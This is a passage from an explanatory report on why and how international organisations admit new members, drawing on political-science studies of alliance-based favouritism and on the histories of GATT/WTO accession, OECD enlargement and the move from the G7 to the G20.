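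The argument explains the pressure to enlarge better than it predicts how members will respond. Anghel and Jones accept that closer supervision doesn't always require new members, but they give no rule for when an agreement with a neighbour will be enough. Their evidence also comes from one organisation, the EU, whose members share far more than those of most international bodies. EU members still decide which states may join, so the EU remains a club in the political sense even if its benefits no longer fit Buchanan's theory.

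The same reasoning suggests that pressure to expand will come from outsiders in some clubs and from members in others. GATT's members could deny their tariff cuts to outsiders, which gave outsiders a reason to apply and members a chance to set terms for entry. Nuclear suppliers can't stop an outside supplier from undercutting their controls, so they have their own reason to admit it.

### Why members might favour their friends

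Neither version of the theory explains much about which states a club will choose. Christina Davis, a political scientist at Harvard, argues that members favour states that share their security interests and keep out rivals. In *Members Only*, an interview with Davis, Genieser compares international organisations to golf clubs, which have hidden rules and require sponsors, rather than soccer teams, which select on performance. Most organisations leave room for such choices. Davis examined 322 founding charters and found that nearly 80 per cent set up selective clubs, according to Myhasiuk's 2025 review of the resulting book, *Discriminatory Clubs*.

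Members have two main reasons to favour friends. Trade and investment make a country richer, and a richer country can afford a stronger military, so members would rather enrich allies than adversaries. A powerful member can also use membership to bargain, by offering entry to a state whose support it wants or holding up a rival's application until the rival gives way on something else. The United States, for example, blocked the start of Iran's WTO entry talks for years and relented in 2005, during negotiations over Iran's nuclear programme.

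Alignment can also affect whether a state applies. A government on good terms with the members can expect an easy negotiation and has less to fear from depending on them for trade.

### Who applied to GATT and the WTO

In *Joining the Club*, Davis and Wilf (2017) tested this on the trade system, where one might expect trade policy to decide who joins. GATT's archives record when each state applied and when it entered, so they could study the two steps separately. They used a duration model, which estimates how different factors affect the chance that a state applies or enters in a given year if it hasn't already. The data run from 1948 to 2014 and cover up to 144 countries for the decision to apply and 80 for the length of the entry talks.

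They measured political alignment in three ways: how democratic a country was, how similarly it and the United States voted in the UN General Assembly, and how many of its allies were already members. The estimates in the table control for the size and wealth of each economy, among other things.

| Factor | Change in the yearly chance of applying | Change in the yearly chance of completing entry talks |
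|---|---|---|
| One more point on a democracy scale from −10 to 10 | 6% higher | 4% higher (weaker evidence) |
| One more point of voting similarity, on a scale from −100 to 100 | 1.3% higher | 1.1% higher |
| One more ally among the members | 6% higher | No significant effect |
| Trade as a share of the economy | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Share of trade that is with members | No significant effect | No significant effect |

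The voting effect looks small only because voting is measured on a long scale. Davis and Wilf compared a country that voted like Bolivia between 1948 and 1987 with one that voted like Bulgaria in the early 1980s, which sided with the United States much less. The country that voted like Bolivia was 23.4 percentage points more likely to have applied in its first year of eligibility, and the gap reached 32.3 points in the 39th year.

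Former colonies of GATT members could join without negotiating, yet those more closely aligned with the members still applied sooner. Alignment therefore seems to affect how much a government wants to join, as well as the terms it expects.

The evidence that members then treat friends better is weaker. Countries that voted more closely with the United States had shorter talks, but the number of allies made no clear difference. Davis and Wilf point out that many allies had entered as founders or former colonies, so they had no talks to measure. They also caution that this kind of data can't establish cause and effect.

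### The pattern across 231 organisations

In *The forces of attraction*, Davis and Pratt (2020) looked for the same pattern in 231 economic organisations between 1949 and 2014. They left out bodies that any state can join, and for regional bodies they left out states outside the region. Each of their 570,695 observations records whether one state belonged to one organisation in one year.

On average, a state had alliances with 15 per cent of an organisation's members. An increase of 27 percentage points in that share raised the probability of membership from 35 to 41 per cent, after controlling for trade with the members. An alliance with the member that had the largest economy raised the probability by 12 percentage points. The results for similarity in UN voting were consistent with those for alliances.

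Alliances influenced who joined both at an organisation's founding and later, but more at the founding. They mattered less where the charter requires a supermajority or unanimity to admit a state, as the WTO's and the OECD's do. They had no significant effect on whether states left.

Alliances might result from shared membership rather than lead to it. To check, Davis and Pratt looked at 68 states that had gained or lost at least ten allies in a single year, as Turkey did when it joined NATO in 1952. Over the next five years, these states were more likely to join organisations with their new allies and less likely to join organisations with their former ones. This is better evidence than the averages, although whatever made a government change its alliances could also have changed its economic plans.

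Davis and Pratt then estimated how much of the overall pattern politics explains by comparing how well two models, one based on alliances and one on trade, fitted each observation. The alliance model accounted for 44.1 per cent of observations and the trade model for 55.9 per cent. When they used ties to the leading member instead of the average member, the alliance share rose to 56.0 per cent. The alliance share was about 30 per cent for democracies and 51 per cent for other states.

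The method behind the main figure divides everything between two explanations, so their shares must add up to 100 per cent even if other factors mattered. The observations also include every year in which a state stayed in or stayed out. The 44 per cent attributed to politics is therefore not the share of admissions that politics caused. The estimate does show that trade ties alone explain membership poorly, even in economic organisations.

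Choosing members this way can make a club work less well, because it may admit friends that aren't ready for its rules and leave out rivals that could contribute. Davis argues that clubs tend to grow too large when their entry rules are vague and they have no way to expel members that break the rules. Some members then look for a smaller club. Stone (2023), in a review of *Discriminatory Clubs*, gives the example of the WTO, where trade bargaining moved towards agreements among fewer countries after the last general round stalled.

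### What the critics dispute

The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China created, does not fit the theory. Gutner notes in another review of *Discriminatory Clubs* that its 57 founding members included Britain, France, Germany and India, none of them aligned with China on security. By 2024 it had 110 approved members and was open to any country that belonged to the World Bank's main lending arm or to the Asian Development Bank. The theory may help explain why Japan and the United States stayed out, but it does not explain why China wanted so many members that were not aligned with it.

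One exception can't overturn a tendency found across 231 organisations, and Davis accepts that alignment is only one criterion among several. The bank would matter more as evidence that the tendency depends on who leads the organisation. Carnegie (2024), in *The Role of Rivals in International Organizations*, suggests that the theory may apply mainly to Western-led bodies, and cites researchers who argue that China uses membership to reach countries with which it has weak ties. The data end in 2014 and include few organisations that could settle the question.

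Carnegie also asks why members wouldn't sometimes hurry to let rivals in, since membership might restrain them or give them a stake in peace. Davis answers that rivals may cheat and use the economic gains to grow stronger. That answer is less persuasive for bodies meant to limit dangerous behaviour, such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which included the Soviet Union from the start.

Stone, who also co-wrote the model in which a large leading state prefers a narrow agreement, asks whether alignment with the United States explains most of the effect. When the United States is a member, the outcomes in Davis's examples nearly always depend on American decisions. The United States did not belong to the European Economic Community, but Britain's closeness to Washington was still a main reason France kept Britain out in the 1960s. Davis and Wilf repeated their test using average alignment with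 the five largest GATT or WTO economies, and alignment still predicted earlier applications. But that group included the United States and, for most of the period, several of its close allies, so the test does little to separate American influence from that of the members in general.

The measures may also not capture security at all. As Stone points out, governments that vote together at the UN and sign alliances often share values or economic ideas. A government might both side with the United States and want to join GATT because it favours open markets. If so, part of what looks like favouritism towards friends would be the agreement on policy that supporters of starting small expect among members.

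### Four questions that divide the three views

The three views make different predictions about whether clubs open up, whether the founders' rules survive, how clubs treat late joiners and what excluded states do.

| Question | Start small and admit others later | Invite most states at the start | Alliances and the benefit decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do clubs open up? | Yes, in stages, as outsiders come to want what the founders want | They can be broad from the start if duties vary | When members want to reward friends, or can't keep outsiders from the benefit |
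| Do the founders' rules survive? | Yes, if they are hard to change and the keenest states enter first | Yes, because new members can take on different duties | Members may bend them for friends, then tighten them or move to a smaller club |
| How do members treat late joiners? | They demand policy changes before entry | They agree duties that suit each state | They go easy on friends and are hard on rivals |
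| What do excluded states do? | They move towards the founders' policies and apply | They contribute less than they would have as members | They court the members, use the benefit from outside or turn to another club |

Many admissions fit more than one explanation, since a close ally with suitable policies would probably get in under any of them. The most informative cases are allies whose policies fell short of the rules and rivals whose policies met them.

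## How GATT grew from 23 members to 166 in the WTO

Half of the governments that belonged to GATT in 1994 had joined without a vote by the existing members. These 64 entered under a clause for former colonies and other newly autonomous territories, which also exempted them from tariff negotiations. The governments that did have to negotiate were a more mixed group than free traders would probably have picked.

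### A stopgap for a larger organisation

The governments that negotiated GATT in Geneva in 1947 were also drafting a charter for an International Trade Organization (ITO). The ITO would have covered employment, investment and commodity agreements as well as trade, and would have had many more members. The governments did not want to delay their tariff cuts until the charter was ready. The US president's authority to cut tariffs without going back to Congress expired in mid-1948, and importers who knew cuts were coming might have held back their orders. So the 23 governments put the cuts in a separate treaty and agreed to apply it "provisionally".

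Governments that applied GATT provisionally took on fairly few obligations. They had to charge the tariffs they had promised and give most-favoured-nation treatment, but they had to follow most of the other rules only as far as their existing laws allowed. The United States, for example, kept a law that let it tax subsidised imports without showing that they had harmed American producers, although GATT required proof of harm. Eight governments began applying the treaty on 1 January 1948, and 14 more signed by the June deadline. Chile missed the deadline and had to join later by accession.

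Governments finished the ITO charter at Havana in March 1948, but the US Congress never approved it, and by the end of 1950 the US government had stopped seeking approval. That left GATT a treaty without an organisation. In 1955 its members agreed to create a smaller body, the Organization for Trade Cooperation, but it never came into being either. GATT never formally entered into force. Only Haiti and Liberia accepted it definitively, according to the WTO's *Article XXVI Acceptance, Entry into Force and Registration*, and Liberia withdrew in 1953.

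The planned organisation also changed who could get into GATT. The 1947 text required every member to consent to a newcomer. But the ITO charter would have let GATT members withhold their tariff cuts from any ITO member that stayed outside GATT, so one government's veto could have denied a country both membership and the tariff cuts. At Havana the members therefore replaced unanimity with a two-thirds vote, as the WTO's *Article XXXIII Accession* explains. Some governments then feared that the majority could force them into a trade agreement with a country they had not accepted, so the members added Article XXXV. It let either side refuse to apply GATT to the other when a newcomer joined, provided the two had not negotiated tariffs with each other. Both changes remained in GATT even though the ITO never opened.

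### Succession and accession

Article XXVI:5(c) covered territories for which a member had already accepted GATT. Once such a territory controlled its own trade policy, it became a member when the responsible member sponsored it by declaring that it had this control. From 1963 the head of the secretariat simply certified that the conditions had been met. The new member took over whatever the colonial power had accepted on its behalf, including any list of tariff limits.

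Some governments did not want those terms. Cambodia asked in 1958 to negotiate its own entry so that it would not inherit France's tariff commitments for Indochina. The members approved its terms in 1962, but Cambodia never signed them. Many other governments put off the decision, because from 1957 members could go on applying GATT to a newly independent country while it decided whether to join. This arrangement had a time limit at first, but members granted every extension and dropped the limit in 1967. Mali, for example, became independent in 1960 and did not join until 1993. While it waited, a country received GATT treatment from members willing to give it and paid nothing towards the budget, but it had no vote and could not bring a trade dispute to GATT.

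All other applicants joined under Article XXXIII. An applicant described its trade policies, answered members' written questions, and negotiated tariffs with any members that wanted to take part. A working party then drafted the terms, and two-thirds of all members had to approve them. Some applicants first joined provisionally. Tunisia did so in 1959 and renewed the arrangement twenty times before becoming a full member in 1990.

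Like the founders, newcomers could also keep laws that conflicted with many of GATT's rules, as long as those laws predated the newcomer's entry terms.

The *Appendix* to the WTO's legal guide to GATT lists when and how each government joined. The table groups these entries by decade and omits governments that had withdrawn or ceased to exist by 1995, so the early totals are slightly low.

| Period | Founders | Joined by accession | Joined by succession | Members at end of period |
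|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1950 | 19 | 8 | 1 | 28 |
| 1951–1960 | – | 6 | 3 | 37 |
| 1961–1970 | – | 11 | 29 | 77 |
| 1971–1980 | – | 5 | 2 | 84 |
| 1981–1990 | – | 8 | 7 | 99 |
| 1991–1994 | – | 7 | 22 | 128 |
| Total | 19 | 45 | 64 | 128 |

The table counts Chile as a founder, although legally it was the first government to accede under Article XXXIII. The table omits four other founders because China, Lebanon and Syria withdrew and Czechoslovakia split in two. Another chapter of the same guide gives 63 successions, but the guide's list has 64 names. Three of these, Hong Kong, Macao and Liechtenstein, were not newly independent states.

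Of the 109 governments that joined after the founding, 59 per cent did so by succession. Fewer of the rest had to bargain than the accession column shows, because Bangladesh, the Czech Republic and Slovakia took on, without new negotiations, the tariff commitments of the states they had belonged to.

The WTO abolished the succession route in 1995. It had 140 members at the end of 2000, 153 in 2010 and 164 in 2020, and it reached 166 in 2024 when Comoros and Timor-Leste joined.

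### Japan in 1955

Japan's entry shows how much the opt-out mattered. The United States lobbied other members to admit its new ally. It even offered to cut its own tariffs for members that cut theirs for Japan, as Davis and Wilf describe. But many members feared a flood of cheap manufactured goods from a country reluctant to open its own market.

Eighteen members negotiated tariffs with Japan in the first half of 1955, and all members then voted by post on admitting it. The rule required two-thirds of all members, so a government that did not reply counted as voting no. GATT's executive secretary, Wyndham White (1955), reminded those that had not yet voted of this in *Accession of Japan*. On 9 August the Press Association reported that 23 of the 34 members had voted in favour, the minimum needed.

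When Japan entered in September, 14 members invoked Article XXXV against it, including Britain, France, Australia, India and Brazil. A member could vote for Japan's entry and still refuse to apply GATT to it, and the Australian government considered doing both. Its trade minister, O'Sullivan, pointed out in *Letter From O'sullivan To Menzies* (1955) that applying GATT would oblige Australia to give Japanese goods full most-favoured-nation tariffs. The prime minister, Menzies, noted in *Submission 484 To Cabinet By Menzies* that if Japan joined, Australia would benefit indirectly from the tariff cuts other members had negotiated with Japan, whether or not Australia applied GATT to Japan, though he thought the benefit would be small.

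When Japan joined GATT, 14 of the 34 members refused to apply the agreement's rules to their trade with it. Those 14 accounted for about half of the existing members' trade, a larger share than their number suggests, according to GATT's own figures for 1949 to 1953, which include the members' overseas territories. At first, GATT's rules therefore governed only about half of the trade that Japan's membership might have covered.

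Most of the large economies that had refused to apply GATT to Japan withdrew their refusals within a decade, Britain in 1963 and France and Australia in 1964. By then the refusals had begun to spread to former colonies, because a colony that joined by succession inherited its ruler's refusal unless it cancelled it. More than thirty countries began their membership with an inherited refusal. The WTO's *Article XXXV Non-application of the Agreement between Particular Contracting Parties* lists Botswana and Lesotho as still refusing in May 1995, forty years after Britain's original decision.

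### Poland and Romania

Tariff cuts by a planned economy were worth very little to other members, because its state trading companies bought what the plan required regardless of the tariff. So when Poland joined in 1967, it promised to increase the value of its imports from GATT members by 7 per cent a year, and the members reviewed its progress annually.

Poland's promised 7 per cent annual rise would double the value of its imports in about ten years. Because the promise was set in value rather than quantity, Poland could keep it without importing anything extra in a year when prices rose by 7 per cent. Poland did not get full GATT treatment in return. Members that already discriminated against Polish goods could continue for a transitional period if they did not tighten their restrictions and gradually relaxed them, according to the treaty text published by Officiële Bekendmakingen (1967),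 the Dutch government's official gazette.

The United States had encouraged Poland to join GATT because it hoped to loosen the country's ties with Moscow. It had given Poland aid since 1957 and most-favoured-nation treatment since 1960, seven years before Poland joined. In late 1982, less than a year after Poland's government had imposed martial law, the United States suspended that treatment, citing Poland's failure to meet its import target. Poland called the decision political. The import promise gave the United States a legal reason that ordinary tariff limits would not have.

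Romania joined in 1971, also with a commitment on imports. US law required the government to refuse to apply GATT to Romania, so the United States took no part in negotiating that commitment. It also refused to apply GATT to Hungary in 1973, and both refusals were still in force in May 1995. Romania looks like another case of members rewarding political independence, since it had kept some distance from Moscow. Hungary fits less well, because it had joined the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968. Bulgaria, which followed the Soviet Union most closely of these countries, applied only in 1986, and its working party first met in 1990.

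### The rush before 1995

Only seven governments joined between 1971 and 1980. From 1986 to 1994, 39 did, for several different reasons.

In Latin America, the main reasons for joining were debt and market reform. Mexico had nearly finished negotiating its entry in 1979 when President López Portillo broke off the talks to show independence from the United States. Three years later the country could no longer service its foreign debts. It needed exports to earn dollars, its creditors favoured freer trade, and a new government began to cut import restrictions. Mexico joined in 1986, followed by Bolivia, Costa Rica and Venezuela in 1990 and by El Salvador, Guatemala, Paraguay and Honduras over the next four years.

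By the end of 1994, the collapse of communist rule in eastern Europe and of the Soviet Union had brought GATT more applicants than new members. The only new members it produced were the Czech Republic and Slovakia, though Slovenia also joined in 1994, after the breakup of Yugoslavia. None of the 15 former Soviet republics had joined. On 1 January 1995, 20 governments were negotiating to join or rejoin, including Russia, Ukraine, China and six smaller former Soviet republics. Members had agreed two months earlier that the number of applicants should not lead them to lower their standards, and entry terms became even stricter under the WTO.

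The coming of the WTO had a more immediate effect on former colonies. Of the 39 newcomers, 26 used the succession route, 19 of them in 1993 and 1994. Most of those 19 had been independent for more than 15 years, so independence can't explain the timing. More likely, they joined then because latecomers would soon have to negotiate their entry like everyone else. Solomon Islands, independent since 1978, became a member on 28 December 1994, four days before the WTO replaced GATT.

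Uzbekistan applied that same month and has still not joined. Its negotiations stopped for 15 years before resuming in 2020. It has finished most of its market-access talks, but the WTO (2026) reported in November that the country still had to pass some laws and agree on limits to its farm support.

### What the growth says about the three views

Decolonisation explains more of GATT's growth than any of the three views of why clubs grow. In 1947 a subcommittee considered just three British territories, Burma, Ceylon and Southern Rhodesia, before proposing the wording that led to the succession clause. Those three joined as founders, and 64 others later joined under the clause. No government had planned for that many members. Without these later entrants, GATT would have had 64 members at the end of 1994, about a third as many as the UN. Some former colonies would have applied anyway, but probably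 later and on terms they had to negotiate.

The idea that clubs start with their keenest supporters and admit others as they come to agree fits Mexico and its neighbours quite well, since they joined after their governments had turned towards freer trade. It fits the rest of the record poorly. India and Brazil were protectionist founders, Poland and Romania joined with planned economies, and members never checked whether the 64 shared their views on trade.

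Alliances help explain why Japan got in, since the United States pressed its case so hard. They do not explain why 14 governments invoked Article XXXV against Japan, because ten of those were also US treaty allies. Those ten put protection from Japanese competition ahead of an American priority. Support from the leading member could win Japan the votes it needed without making other members open their markets.

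On balance, this record supports inviting most states at the start, even though most of GATT's eventual members joined later. The main argument for doing so is that a treaty can include reluctant states if their duties can differ. GATT's members had separate tariff lists and could keep many old laws, and Poland could promise to import goods where others promised tariff cuts. These allowances let in very different economies without requiring existing members to raise their tariffs. But they also made some memberships much weaker than others, most obviously Japan's in 1955.

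## How the OECD chose its new members

The OECD has grown from 20 members in 1961 to 38 today, but its membership has stayed at about a fifth the size of the UN's. GATT admitted most of its newcomers under a clause for former colonies. The OECD has no such clause, so every newcomer has needed an invitation from all existing members.

### From the Marshall Plan to 38 members

In 1948, 16 European governments set up the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation (OEEC) to coordinate their use of American aid under the Marshall Plan. West Germany and Spain joined later. By 1960 the aid had ended, and the 18 European members agreed with the United States and Canada to replace the OEEC with an organisation that had wider aims, the OECD, which began work in 1961. Most of its founders were therefore members because they had taken part in the Marshall Plan, and nobody reviewed their policies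 before they signed.

Japan joined in 1964, Finland in 1969, Australia in 1971 and New Zealand in 1973. Then no country joined for about 20 years. In *A Strategy for Enlargement and Outreach*, a report for the other members, Japan's ambassador explained the pause by noting that the OECD of 1973 seemed to include all the democratic societies that mattered in the world market economy (Noboru, 2004). But three of its members, Greece, Portugal and Spain, were dictatorships in 1973.

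The end of the Cold War brought new applicants. Mexico joined in 1994, the Czech Republic in 1995, Hungary, Poland and South Korea in 1996, and Slovakia in 2000. By 2004 another 16 countries had expressed interest, and Noboru admitted that members had put off deciding what to do about them. According to the OECD's *Accession to the Organisation*, eight more countries have joined since: Chile, Estonia, Israel and Slovenia in 2010, Latvia in 2016, Lithuania in 2018, Colombia in 2020 and Costa Rica in 2021.

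Members wanted the OECD to grow because their share of the world economy was shrinking, and with it their influence over other organisations and the policies of large non-members. But growth threatened the way the OECD works. Much of its value comes from committees in which officials review one another's policies, and each new member adds another country to review. The OECD's staff estimated that going from 30 members to 45 would increase this work by about half, and the Secretary-General thought that many committees were already near their limit.

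The economic theory of clubs describes this crowding, but members never settled on a best size. In 2004 the staff suggested a limit of 40 to 45 members, and the plans for renovating the headquarters assumed 40. By 2017 members could foresee as many as 50, a figure the OECD's *Framework for the Consideration of Prospective Members* (2017) calls "neither a target nor a ceiling". They arrived at that number largely by adding up the countries that might want to join.

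### Four criteria that leave most of the choice open

Noboru's working group agreed on four criteria for choosing candidates, and members still use them.

| Criterion | What members ask | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Like-mindedness | Does the country share the members' values? | Members agreed on a market economy and democratic principles, but not on other tests such as income or human rights |
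| Significant player | Can it contribute across the main committees, or do its policies affect the members? | It need not have a large economy, population or share of trade |
| Mutual benefit | Would the OECD gain as well as the country? | Noboru accepted that this is essentially a subjective judgement |
| Global considerations | Would it improve the overall balance of the membership? | Some members took this to mean geographical spread, and others wanted to treat it as part of mutual benefit |

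No criterion ranks above another, and a country can be strong on one and weak on another. Costa Rica, with about five million people, could qualify mainly on shared values, and Indonesia, with more than 280 million, mainly on its importance. A country doesn't have to meet the criteria before talks begin. When the Council opened talks with six countries in 2022, its *Resolution of the Council on the Opening of Accession Discussions* said only that they had "made progress" towards fulfilling them.

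The 2017 framework added some firmer evidence, such as whether a country has completed at least one OECD review of its policies. But it confirmed that the decision to open talks is the Council's "sole prerogative". Noboru had earlier called membership "ultimately and fundamentally a political decision".

The criteria were supposed to make enlargement more strategic. Members had previously responded to whichever countries asked to join, and Noboru wanted them to seek out countries that would strengthen the organisation. His report named six large outsiders (Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Russia and South Africa), none of which has joined. Four of the eight countries that joined after 2004 were small states that had entered the European Union that year. Some members had argued that leaving the EU's newest members outside the OECD would be politically awkward, while others had warned against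 admitting too many countries from one region.

### Turkey, Mexico and Russia

Turkey would have struggled to meet these criteria in December 1960, when a military government that had seized power that May signed the OECD convention. Portugal and Spain were dictatorships when they signed. All three were useful to the West in the Cold War, and Noboru described the early OECD as a "transatlantic economic alliance". This supports the view that alliances decide who gets in, but only if they include countries aligned with the West without a defence treaty. Austria, Ireland, Sweden and Switzerland were founders but belonged to no military alliance, and Finland belonged to none when it joined.

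Mexico had to go through an admission process, but Davis points out that it joined before it was fully democratic or had a high income. She concludes that closeness to the United States and Europe mattered as much as economic policy in decisions like this one and the later admission of Colombia. Mexico's free trade agreement with the United States and Canada had taken effect a few months before it joined. The agreement brought Mexico closer to two OECD members, but it was also evidence that Mexico had accepted market rules, so we can't tell from this case which mattered more.

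Russia had been interested in joining since the mid-1990s, and by 2004 the OECD had recognised Russian membership as a shared aim. The Council opened talks with Russia in 2007, alongside Chile, Estonia, Israel and Slovenia. The other four joined in 2010. According to Davis, Russia progressed more slowly because reviews found problems with its banks and with corruption. Members paused the talks in 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, and ended the process after a Council meeting on 25 February 2022, the day after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

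Members opened talks with Russia, which they would have had little reason to do if they had simply wanted to keep rivals out. For seven years they seem to have used the prospect of membership to encourage reform, and Russia's policies were enough to explain the delays. But both times members halted the process, they were responding to an attack on Ukraine, not to a failed committee review. Members can treat such an attack as evidence that a country doesn't share their values, so they can easily fit a decision about security within the membership criteria.

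### What Indonesia has to do to join

Indonesia had worked closely with the OECD since 2007 as one of its "Key Partners", a group of large non-members. The OECD Council opened accession talks with Indonesia on 20 February 2024 and adopted a roadmap on 29 March, which sets out the terms and steps for one candidate. Adopting the roadmap does not commit members to inviting Indonesia to join (OECD, 2024).

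Indonesia then had to compare its laws and policies with every OECD legal instrument that applies to all members. Where its laws or policies fell short, it had to propose changes and a timetable. It submitted this self-assessment, called an initial memorandum, in June 2025 and asked at the same time to join the OECD's convention against bribing foreign officials. The OECD (2025) announced that 25 expert committees could then begin their reviews.

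Each committee works from a background report by the OECD's staff and questions Indonesian officials, often over several rounds. It examines whether Indonesia is willing and able to apply the legal instruments in its field, and how the country's policies compare with what the OECD regards as best practice. It then lists the reforms Indonesia must adopt before it will finish its review.

The requirements reach far into domestic policy. Indonesia must make it a crime to bribe foreign officials, for example, and restrict foreign investment only in sectors where such restrictions are not uncommon in OECD countries. It also needs a timetable for ending its remaining controls on short-term capital movements. The environment committee will look for policies that aim for net-zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050 and an end to deforestation by 2030.

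After every committee has given a formal opinion, Indonesia will submit a final statement accepting the obligations of membership. The Council will then vote on whether to invite it, and any one member can block the invitation, even if every committee is satisfied. If invited, Indonesia will sign an accession agreement and complete its own legal procedures before becoming a member. Indonesia pays for the whole process, including OECD staff time, and may have to report on its reforms after it joins.

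The Council can halt a candidate's accession process at any time, but only by consensus, so a government that is alone in opposing the candidate may have to wait until the final vote to block it. Candidates can therefore spend years changing their laws without knowing whether every member will let them join.

### Where the eight candidates stand

None of the eight current candidates had joined by the end of November 2026.

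| Candidate | Talks opened | Roadmap adopted | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romania | January 2022 | June 2022 | Its government considers the technical work complete |
| Brazil, Bulgaria, Croatia, Peru | January 2022 | June 2022 | Still in the process |
| Argentina | January 2022 | March 2024 | Still in the process |
| Indonesia | February 2024 | March 2024 | Committee reviews began after its June 2025 memorandum |
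| Thailand | June 2024 | July 2024 | Committee reviews began after its December 2025 memorandum |

Romania is the candidate closest to joining. *România a bifat toate condițiile tehnice pentru OCDE* (Gheorghe, 2026) reported on 1 September that the country's president considered all 25 groups of technical conditions met and was waiting for a political decision. In October Luca Niculescu, the former lead negotiator and prime minister-designate, cited more than 100 reforms and said one "small detail" remained for a government with full powers to resolve, according to *PM-designate Niculescu on Romania's accession to OECD* (AGERPRES, 2026).

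Earlier candidates took three to seven years to join. Latvia and Colombia began talks on the same day in May 2013, but Latvia joined in July 2016 and Colombia in April 2020. Lithuania and Costa Rica also started together, in April 2015, and Lithuania joined almost three years sooner.

Members may have been more lenient with Latvia and Lithuania because the two were NATO allies. A simpler explanation is that both had already rewritten many of their laws to enter the European Union. Neither explanation works for every candidate. Chile joined after about three years without belonging to either organisation, while Romania belongs to both and has been waiting for nearly five.

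### What became of the founders' rules

The 1960 convention still governs the OECD, and the biggest change since then is how much a newcomer must accept. The founders began with a short treaty and a small body of rules, some inherited from the OEEC. Members have since added instruments on bribery, taxation, multinational companies, the environment and many other subjects. Founders could object or abstain when each of these came up, which a late joiner can't do with rules that already exist.

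Members have also become stricter about exceptions. In 2004 the OECD's lawyers explained that newcomers had to accept the organisation's internal rules in full, but could enter reservations to its policy instruments if the Council agreed. Indonesia can enter reservations only where they are in line with existing members' practice, and before the process ends it must make every reform the committees consider essential. Countries that began talks in 2007 or later have also had to report to some committees after joining, which the founders never did.

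These changes fit the case for starting small quite well. New members have not weakened the founders' rules, and existing members have demanded reforms from candidates before admitting them. But much of what Indonesia must now adopt was written long after 1961, and some of the members that wrote it had joined late, so the founders did not begin with a deep agreement and then protect it.

Members changed the voting rules with enlargement in mind. Noboru's group agreed unanimously that the OECD had to improve its decision-making before admitting more members. In April 2004 the Council approved a two-year trial of majority voting on the work programme, the division of the budget and the future of committees. If consensus failed, 60 per cent of members, then 18 of 30, could make a decision unless at least three members who together paid at least 25 per cent of the main budget opposed it.

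In 2006 the OECD widened its use of majority voting, again to prepare for new members (OECD, *Résolutions du Conseil sur la gouvernance de l'Organisation*, 2015). Members did not have to amend the convention, because it already let them agree unanimously on other voting rules for special cases. TUAC (2006), the committee that represents trade unions at the OECD, noted that the new system covered only "a limited number of issues". The Council opened talks with the next five candidates in 2007 and revised the details of the voting system in 2014.

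Majority voting has made it harder for one government to hold up the running of the organisation. But the Council still generally decides by mutual agreement, and each member can still veto admissions. If Romania joins before the other seven candidates, it will be able to veto any of them.

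## From the G7 to the G20

Governments that want to include more countries can add members to their club or set up a larger one that contains it. The G7 has done both, admitting Canada and Russia and creating the G20 to bring in other countries.

### Canada gets a seat and Russia loses one

Six leaders met at Rambouillet in 1975 to seek a joint response to inflation and recession. France, the host, had resisted inviting Canada, but US President Gerald Ford brought Canada in when he hosted the next summit, in Puerto Rico in June 1976. Canada joined without undergoing a policy review or signing entry terms.

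Russia joined gradually. Mikhail Gorbachev met the seven leaders alongside their 1991 London summit, Boris Yeltsin joined their political discussions from 1994, and Russia became a full participant in 1998, when the group became the G8. Russia was neither rich nor an established democracy, and three months after the 1998 summit it defaulted on part of its debt. The seven hoped a seat would strengthen Yeltsin at home and make it easier for him to accept NATO's expansion. They still mostly excluded Russia from their finance ministers' meetings.

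In March 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, the seven announced that they would skip the summit Russia was due to host in Sochi, and they met in Brussels without Russia instead. The group had no expulsion procedure, so the seven only had to agree among themselves.

The absence of Australia and South Korea from the G7 is harder to explain than Russia's case. Both countries are rich democracies, US treaty allies and occasional guests at G7 summits. If clubs admit outsiders who come to share the founders' views, or reward friends with membership, both should have seats by now. The economic theory of clubs explains their absence better, since each new seat makes it harder for the leaders to talk frankly.

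### The finance ministers' G20

The financial crisis that began in Thailand in 1997 spread through Asia and then to Russia and Latin America. The G7 could not deal with it without the governments concerned. The United States convened a group of 22 countries in 1998, and those left out complained. A group of 33 met twice in early 1999 but was too big for informal discussion.

One alternative was to give decision-making powers to an IMF committee that represented every IMF member, at least indirectly. According to *The Group of Twenty*, a 2007 history by a study group of G20 members, some G7 governments worried that this would weaken the IMF's executive board. Others noted that several important countries would not have taken part directly. The political scientist John Kirton wrote in the G20 Research Group's *The G20* in November 1999 that France and Italy preferred to work through the IMF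 and opposed any new group.

The G7 finance ministers' deputies drew up the membership list that summer. They had no written criteria, but they wanted countries from every region that mattered to the world economy and could help keep it stable. They also thought more than 20 countries would be too many for a frank discussion, and they limited each delegation to three people. Sources disagree about who in the G7 governments chose the countries. Dobson (2024), in *The G20 and its position within global governance*, credits the list to rough calculations by Paul Martin and Lawrence Summers, the Canadian and US finance ministers. An archived Wikipedia article, *G-20 major economies*, instead names the officials Timothy Geithner of the United States and Caio Koch-Weser of Germany.

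Every draft list of G20 members included China. Some left out Australia, South Korea, Turkey and Saudi Arabia, which all had close security ties with the United States, and Kirton reports that Saudi Arabia finally won its place because of its money. Economic weight therefore seems to have counted for more than alliances, at least for the largest countries. Politics mattered more for the last few seats. The G7 kept one seat open for Indonesia until G7 members were satisfied with its transition to democracy, and some members preferred Thailand to Malaysia partly because Thailand had no currency controls.

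The deputies ruled out any more European countries because four were already in the G7, and gave the European Union a seat instead. South Africa was the only African country they invited, in part because the group would deal with financial stability and not development. The group had 19 countries, but the deputies rejected the name "G-19" for fear of encouraging more applicants. They preferred twenty, a round number "suggesting finality".

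### Why the leaders came in 2008

By 2008 the G7 had lost much of its economic weight. In *Twenty years of the G20*, Bery, Biondi and Brekelmans adjust each member's output for differences in prices. On their figures, the G20's ten emerging economies together produced about half as much as the G7 in 1992 and about a third more than the G7 in 2018. The G20 members outside the G7 also increased their share of the world's foreign currency reserves, from 14 per cent in 1991 to 43 per cent in 2006.

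In 2007 the G8 began a regular dialogue with Brazil, China, India, Mexico and South Africa, but these five remained guests rather than members. Then the banking crisis spread from Wall Street to Europe, and the G7 needed other governments to spend, lend and keep their markets open. China's huge investment programme became one of the main supports for world demand.

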